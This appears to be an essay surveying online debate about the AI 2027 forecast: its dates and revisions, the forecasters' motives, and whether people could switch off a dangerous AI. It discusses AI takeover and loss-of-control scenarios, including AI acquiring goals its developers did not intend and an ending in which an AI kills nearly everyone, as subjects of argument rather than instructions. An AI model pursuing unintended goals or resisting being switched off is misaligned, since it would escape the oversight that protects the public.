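### The reaction on Hacker News

In the thread on titotal's critique, TimPC called it fairly strong and said the parts of the maths they had looked at were correct. yodon was surprised by how little the two sides seemed to disagree, since both apparently expected superhuman AI between about 2027 and 2032. LegionMammal978 pointed out that titotal had deliberately given no dates and objected to people making life decisions based on such models. One of the six curves titotal drew to show the range of possible futures never reaches a superhuman coder.

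serjester accused the forecasters of hardly modelling their confidence at all, which is wrong, given ranges that stretch past 2050. lubujackson had a better point, that a five-year task needs far more input and intent than a ten-minute one. The benchmark model does allow for that under "vague goals", but Lifland's central estimate was only six months.

staunton thought the whole critique was a mistake. Such forecasting was "fundamentally bullshit", and a long technical rebuttal made it look respectable and let the authors thank people for finding minor issues. The authors did more or less that. But a flat dismissal would not have revealed that the graph was wrong or that a central formula contradicted its authors' own estimates.

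evilantnie thought that arguing about growth exponents distracted from the real question of what it means to generalise intelligence and agency, and how much we can learn about that from scaling laws. vonneumannstan compared this to dinosaurs debating the smell of the asteroid. The argument about exponents is more closely related to generalisation than evilantnie suggested, because the 10% reduction is a guess about how well skill at short tasks carries over to long ones.

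In the thread on Mowshowitz's analysis, old_man_cato asked what the website was for if its forecast was only a guess. shaldengeki answered that the authors had written the story before the model and that the two were basically unrelated. That is an overstatement, since Lifland said the modelling was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028.

### The date in the title

Aurornis complained in May 2025 that the authors didn't believe their own title. Alexander had written that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other team members had later dates. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because it would be "annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Aurornis judged how seriously to take the exercise by the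 remark about annoyance.

When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median can fall well after its most likely year. Lifland's first benchmark model had 2027 as its most likely year and December 2028 as its median. AI 2027 added a note about the most likely year to its front page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that detail makes any story less likely to come true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

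throw310822 replied to Aurornis that it hardly mattered whether the date was 2027, 2028 or 2032. For the question of whether governments should prepare, that is reasonable. It is less convincing as a defence of a forecast with a year in its name, and mitthrowaway2, who worries about AI catastrophe, expected the most likely result to be a big loss of credibility in 2028.

kypro, who also thinks catastrophe likely, argued that precise dates let critics pick at the details and then dismiss the wider risk. kypro preferred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more general arguments. But eholk had read both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and AI 2027, and AI 2027 had affected them more, because Bostrom's dangers had seemed too distant to matter in their lifetime. Specific dates probably attract attention and ridicule for the same reason.

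### Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast

Supporters often cited Kokotajlo's record. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI progress. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take the forecast for a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it.

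Some commenters in the April 2025 thread were just as impressed. But another argued that the essay looked accurate because its safest claims, such as models getting bigger and better, had come true, and that its details were weaker. It had predicted training runs lasting a year, and described recommendation software nudging people away from hate speech. Someone else noted that it said a lot about chatbots and political censorship but little about job losses.

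The essay is some evidence of skill, because getting the general direction right was harder in 2021 than it looked by 2025. But it is a single forecast that people remember because it did well, and it stopped before the period in which AI takes over AI research. Success at predicting better chatbots is little evidence of how fast that would go.

### Revised dates and the authors' own scoring

Lifland had changed both models before titotal published. His May 2025 update moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmark model's median from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

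The authors replaced both models at the end of 2025 and began forecasting an "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone. A company has one when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029. In response to news coverage of the later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) to correct what they saw as misunderstandings. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median earlier, to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

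In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to spring 2028.

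This avoids a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, and an Anthropic staff survey gave 4. With his other figures unchanged, a value of 1.04 implies a wait of 44 months, and 4 implies 13 months. Models using uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. However, the same three people chose the parameters for all of the models, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

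They have also graded the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By August their estimate was 70–90%. The AI Futures Project judged the prediction that China would lag by six months about right, but China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves, although they published the estimates behind it.

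On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

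The reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this the authors calculated that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2. In August the authors had found research speed-up well behind most of their other measures. Such a large change in three months may be due as much to a new estimate as to faster progress.

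## Disputes over the forecasters' motives and the dangers they describe

AI 2027's dates depend heavily on its authors' judgement, so some Hacker News users wanted to know who the authors were and who paid them. Put together from several comments, their argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies gain money and influence when people believe AGI is near.
2. The forecasters come from those companies or depend on the AI industry for money.
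3. Their forecasts therefore deserve less trust.

### "Eat meat, said the butcher"

In the thread on Gary Marcus's essay, baxtr asked how people got from language models, which baxtr considered great tools, to a world with no work. Surgical_fire answered that people believed those who had invested heavily in AI being the next boom: "Eat meat, said the butcher". JKCalhoun distrusted the forecast because fear attracts attention and "smells like marketing".

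Boshalfoshal gave a milder explanation, under which the forecasters could be sincere but still biased. The commenter said that most people in AI were science-fiction enthusiasts who wanted to be part of something larger than themselves, and that their companies stood to profit from both the excitement and AGI itself.

When someone in the April 2025 thread asked who was paying the authors, another user called the question conspiratorial, because the AI 2027 website names them and their careers are public. That answers a charge of concealment, but people can still have a conflict of interest after disclosing it. Someone in the thread posted a list of the project's team that included Jonas Vollmer, whose investment firm had invested early in Anthropic. Vollmer isn't one of the five authors, but he is a better example of a financial tie than any the suspicious commenters offered.

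The argument fits Kokotajlo less well. He left OpenAI over safety concerns, and in one ending of his scenario the leading AI company's product kills nearly everyone. In the thread on titotal's critique, cwillu wrote that the straightforward response to such a danger is to stop development. AI companies weren't pushing for that, so cwillu doubted that the warnings came from their marketing.

Companies can still benefit from warnings they didn't write. A technology powerful enough to threaten humanity sounds worth investing in, and a company can present itself as the careful one that ought to build it. In the April thread, one user quoted Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Another found this ironic, since Altman had gone on to run OpenAI.

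Commenters in the same thread disagreed about a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One user found it persuasive because many signatories had financial reasons not to sign. Another suggested that the signatories had left out climate change to avoid regulation of their data centres' energy use. Both explanations are consistent with signing the statement, so it is hard to infer the signatories' motives from their signatures.

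### SE Gyges's essay

The writer SE Gyges made the argument at greater length in *AGI: Probably Not 2027* (2025), which calls AI 2027 "OpenAI's Investor Pitch". Gyges reasoned that OpenAI would probably fail as a company if something like AI 2027 didn't come true, and that so much money encourages people to come up with stories that suit investors. On this account nobody has to be lying, because well-meaning people can become too immersed in those stories to question them.

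Gyges also found evidence in the plot. OpenBrain, which Gyges took to be OpenAI, pulls away from its American rivals. Only an American AI ends up with the goals its makers intended, so making AI safe and beating China become the same project. In the "slowdown" ending, the president effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Gyges remarked that this would be extremely good for OpenAI if the company could make it happen.

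A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to the essay by citing Kokotajlo's resignation and a footnote in AI 2027, which says its authors hope their scenario does not happen and are not trying to bring it about. Gyges answered that resigning showed one serious disagreement with OpenAI, but that Kokotajlo had probably kept most of the company's assumptions. When asked for an example of a major disagreement, Gyges suggested thinking that language models were completely the wrong approach, or that any reasonable timeline was ten years or more.

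This makes the argument circular. If only people who expect AGI to take a decade or more count as independent of OpenAI, no independent person can agree with AI 2027, whatever the evidence. Gyges's reading of the plot is stronger because it identifies choices the authors could have made differently. But it is evidence about how they told the story more than about the dates, which came largely from elsewhere.

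Gyges's technical criticism was weaker. In the essay, Gyges offered to bet any amount that coding assistants would not make OpenAI's algorithmic progress 50% faster than its competitors' in early 2026. AI 2027 had actually predicted that OpenBrain would progress 50% faster than it would have without AI. Gyges admitted the mistake but didn't believe the corrected claim either. The forecasters' November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was above 50%, but it was too uncertain to settle the disagreement. Better measurements could settle it regardless of anyone's motives.

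### Why a motive can't refute a forecast

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and a company announces that it is. If the company would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate to only about 21%. The company's interest makes its announcement very weak evidence, but the reader would still need an argument about AI to go below 20%.

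Suspicion about motives can still help people decide what to check. Titotal found the misleading graph by comparing it with the model's code, which anyone could do without knowing who funded the forecasters. Numbers that forecasters choose by judgement, such as the 45% chance of superexponential growth, are harder to check, and forecasters could easily bias them without noticing.

Users also questioned the sceptics' motives. One in the April thread thought many people on Hacker News had a strong financial incentive to deny that AI threatened their jobs, or that the products they were building carried risks. In the Marcus thread, mountainriver accused Marcus, the sceptic, of having found an audience and "peddling his fears". Anyone who discounts Kokotajlo's views because of his background should also discount a programmer's reassurance about programming jobs.

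After someone compared belief in AGI to belief in the Second Coming, another April commenter thought a crusade was a better comparison. If the people predicting a crusade are also spending billions of dollars to start one, their interest makes it more likely to happen. Spending can't make an impossible technology possible, but it is a reason to examine what these people plan to do as well as their motives.

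Kypro, who put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, added in the critique thread that there is almost nothing to gain from predicting it correctly, because nobody can benefit from saying "I told you so". That is true, but a forecaster can still profit from being believed beforehand. Godelski mocked a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone, with the line "Take us seriously, buy our book!" Ben_w replied that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Godelski answered that Hinton had said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. This was a better objection than the joke about the book, because other people can check a forecaster's record.

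### Aschenbrenner's fund

Nobody in the Marcus thread brought up Aschenbrenner, although he has a much clearer financial stake than the AI 2027 team. His investment firm is built around the AGI he forecast. If his essays persuade other investors, they may buy the same stocks he holds, and he gains whether or not AGI arrives. The fund is also evidence that he believes what he wrote, since he is acting on it.

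Borrowing can ruin an investor who is right about the technology, so the fund's emergency sales in 2026 don't show that his forecast was wrong.

Suppose a fund has $100 million from its investors, borrows another $100 million and buys shares with all of it. If the shares fall by 30%, they are worth $140 million. The fund still owes $100 million, so its investors have lost 60% of their money. If the lender then forces it to sell, the fund can't benefit even if the shares later triple.

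A fund can also make money from AI without AGI. Chip makers and power companies profit while AI companies keep building data centres, even if the models trained there never do a researcher's job. Returns depend on which companies earn the profits, when they earn them and how much of this was already reflected in the share price. Years of good results would show that Aschenbrenner understood the market for AI infrastructure. Testing the essay's central claim, that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027, requires measuring what the models can do.

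Betting on catastrophe is harder still. Thatguysaguy explained that such bets do exist. The person who expects the world to end receives cash now and repays several times as much if it survives. Radicalcentrist asked how anyone would collect $10 million in ten years from someone who had taken $1 million to spend it. A third party could hold the money, but spencerflem noted that the person expecting the end would then lose the benefit of being paid early. Ignoring interest, a bet with a tenfold repayment favours the pessimist only if the chance of catastrophe is above 90%. Someone who thinks the chance is 20%, which is still alarming, should refuse it. Thatguysaguy said the cases he had seen involved public intellectuals and fairly modest sums.

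### Could people switch it off?

Mattlondon thought a dangerous AI would have nowhere to go because it would need a huge data centre, so people could "literally pull the plug". Mattlondon was more worried that people would gradually come to rely on AI until it was "too big to fail". But if the threat became serious enough, Mattlondon thought, people would just have to switch it off and go back to living roughly as they did in 2020.

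Rytill objected to the word "just", arguing that even with a switch, turning off a profitable technology would hurt the people who depended on it, and a great many of them would have to agree to do it.

Coffeemug expected disconnecting an AI to do more harm the more people depended on it. If AI had come to run food production, energy and sanitation, losing it would take people back to about 1700, or worse, because earlier generations have already used up the resources that were easy to reach. Mattlondon replied that knowledge would survive in books. That would help people rebuild, but they would need food and clean water in the meantime. Dragonwriter observed that the worse the consequences of disconnecting an AI, the more people will put up with before disconnecting it.

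Agreement may be harder to get than mattlondon assumed. Raffael_de compared the situation to a monarchy, where a king stays in power because enough people benefit from their place in the system. Recursing pointed to attempts to restrict TikTok and predicted that people would dismiss any warning about AI as science fiction or say that China would carry on regardless.

The US vice president, JD Vance, gave some support to this in a 2025 interview, in which he said he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. SE Gyges took the answer as proof that AI 2027 had failed to make a pause seem reasonable. Another reader thought it was a success that Vance hadn't dismissed the idea, given that Washington had spent a decade worrying about competition with China. Either way, Vance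 described the same difficulty as rytill, and the committee in AI 2027 faces the same choice over Agent-4.

When someone in the April thread said they thought political pressure could delay AI by a couple of months at best, another user named human cloning, biological weapons and Antarctica as cases where countries had held back. These examples show that restraint is possible, but none offered companies anything like the profits they expect from AI, and ordinary businesses had not come to depend on them. They are therefore better evidence that countries could agree on limits early than that they could switch AI off once businesses rely on it.

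Jazzyjackson questioned the premise of the exchange, asking why a mind with no body and no fear of death would develop aims of its own. AI 2027 assumes that training can give an AI goals its developers didn't intend, and mattlondon's opponents mostly took this for granted. Ben_w answered the broader worry by pointing out that cancer and Ebola kill people without being clever. These examples show that something can be dangerous without wanting anything, but not that AI will be dangerous. Commenters offered little direct argument in reply to jazzyjackson's doubt about where an AI's goals would come from.

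### Present harms and future ones

Sensanaty thought the argument about superintelligence distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. Companies were using AI to decide who got a job, who was fined based on a blurry image and who lost access to a dominant online platform. Scammers were using it too, because they cared more about quantity than quality. AI could be dangerous without being good at any of this, as long as executives believed it was good enough and connected it to important systems. Sensanaty blamed AI companies' chief executives for promoting science-fiction scenarios that made their products look more impressive.

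Cwillu replied with a parody in which someone dismisses the atomic bomb as hype and says the real danger of nuclear technology is radioactive waste. Ifdefdebug objected that the bomb came before the reactor, but physicists ran a reactor in 1942 as part of the work that led to the bomb. Ifdefdebug's better objection was that physicists knew the chain reaction was real, whereas an uncontrollable AI was hypothetical. The parody shows that a technology can have both mundane and catastrophic dangers, but not that AI does.

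Dinfinity called sensanaty's priorities short-sighted, arguing that if China developed AGI first and used it to dominate the world, or lost control of it, it would be too late to start thinking about the problem. Dinfinity didn't object to people working on short-term problems, only to their scorn for those who looked further ahead. The risk of starting too late is a good reason for some people to prepare early, even if the danger is unlikely, but it doesn't show how many people should or how much they should give up to do it.

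Sensanaty's complaint holds only if worrying about superintelligence leaves less attention for unfair hiring software. That may be true of newspaper coverage or research money, but sensanaty gave no evidence of it. LegionMammal978 noted that titotal, whose work had started the thread, also considers social harm from AI a more plausible near-term threat than a sudden leap to superintelligence. Kypro expected superintelligence within ten years, but thought people who worried about it paid too little attention to the chance that more limited AI would bring down civilisation first.

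Some precautions would address both sides' fears. Sensanaty feared that careless companies would connect unreliable AI to important systems, and mattlondon feared that society would come to depend on AI too heavily to turn it off. A hospital or power company could reduce both dangers by testing an AI before relying on it and keeping people who could do the work without it.
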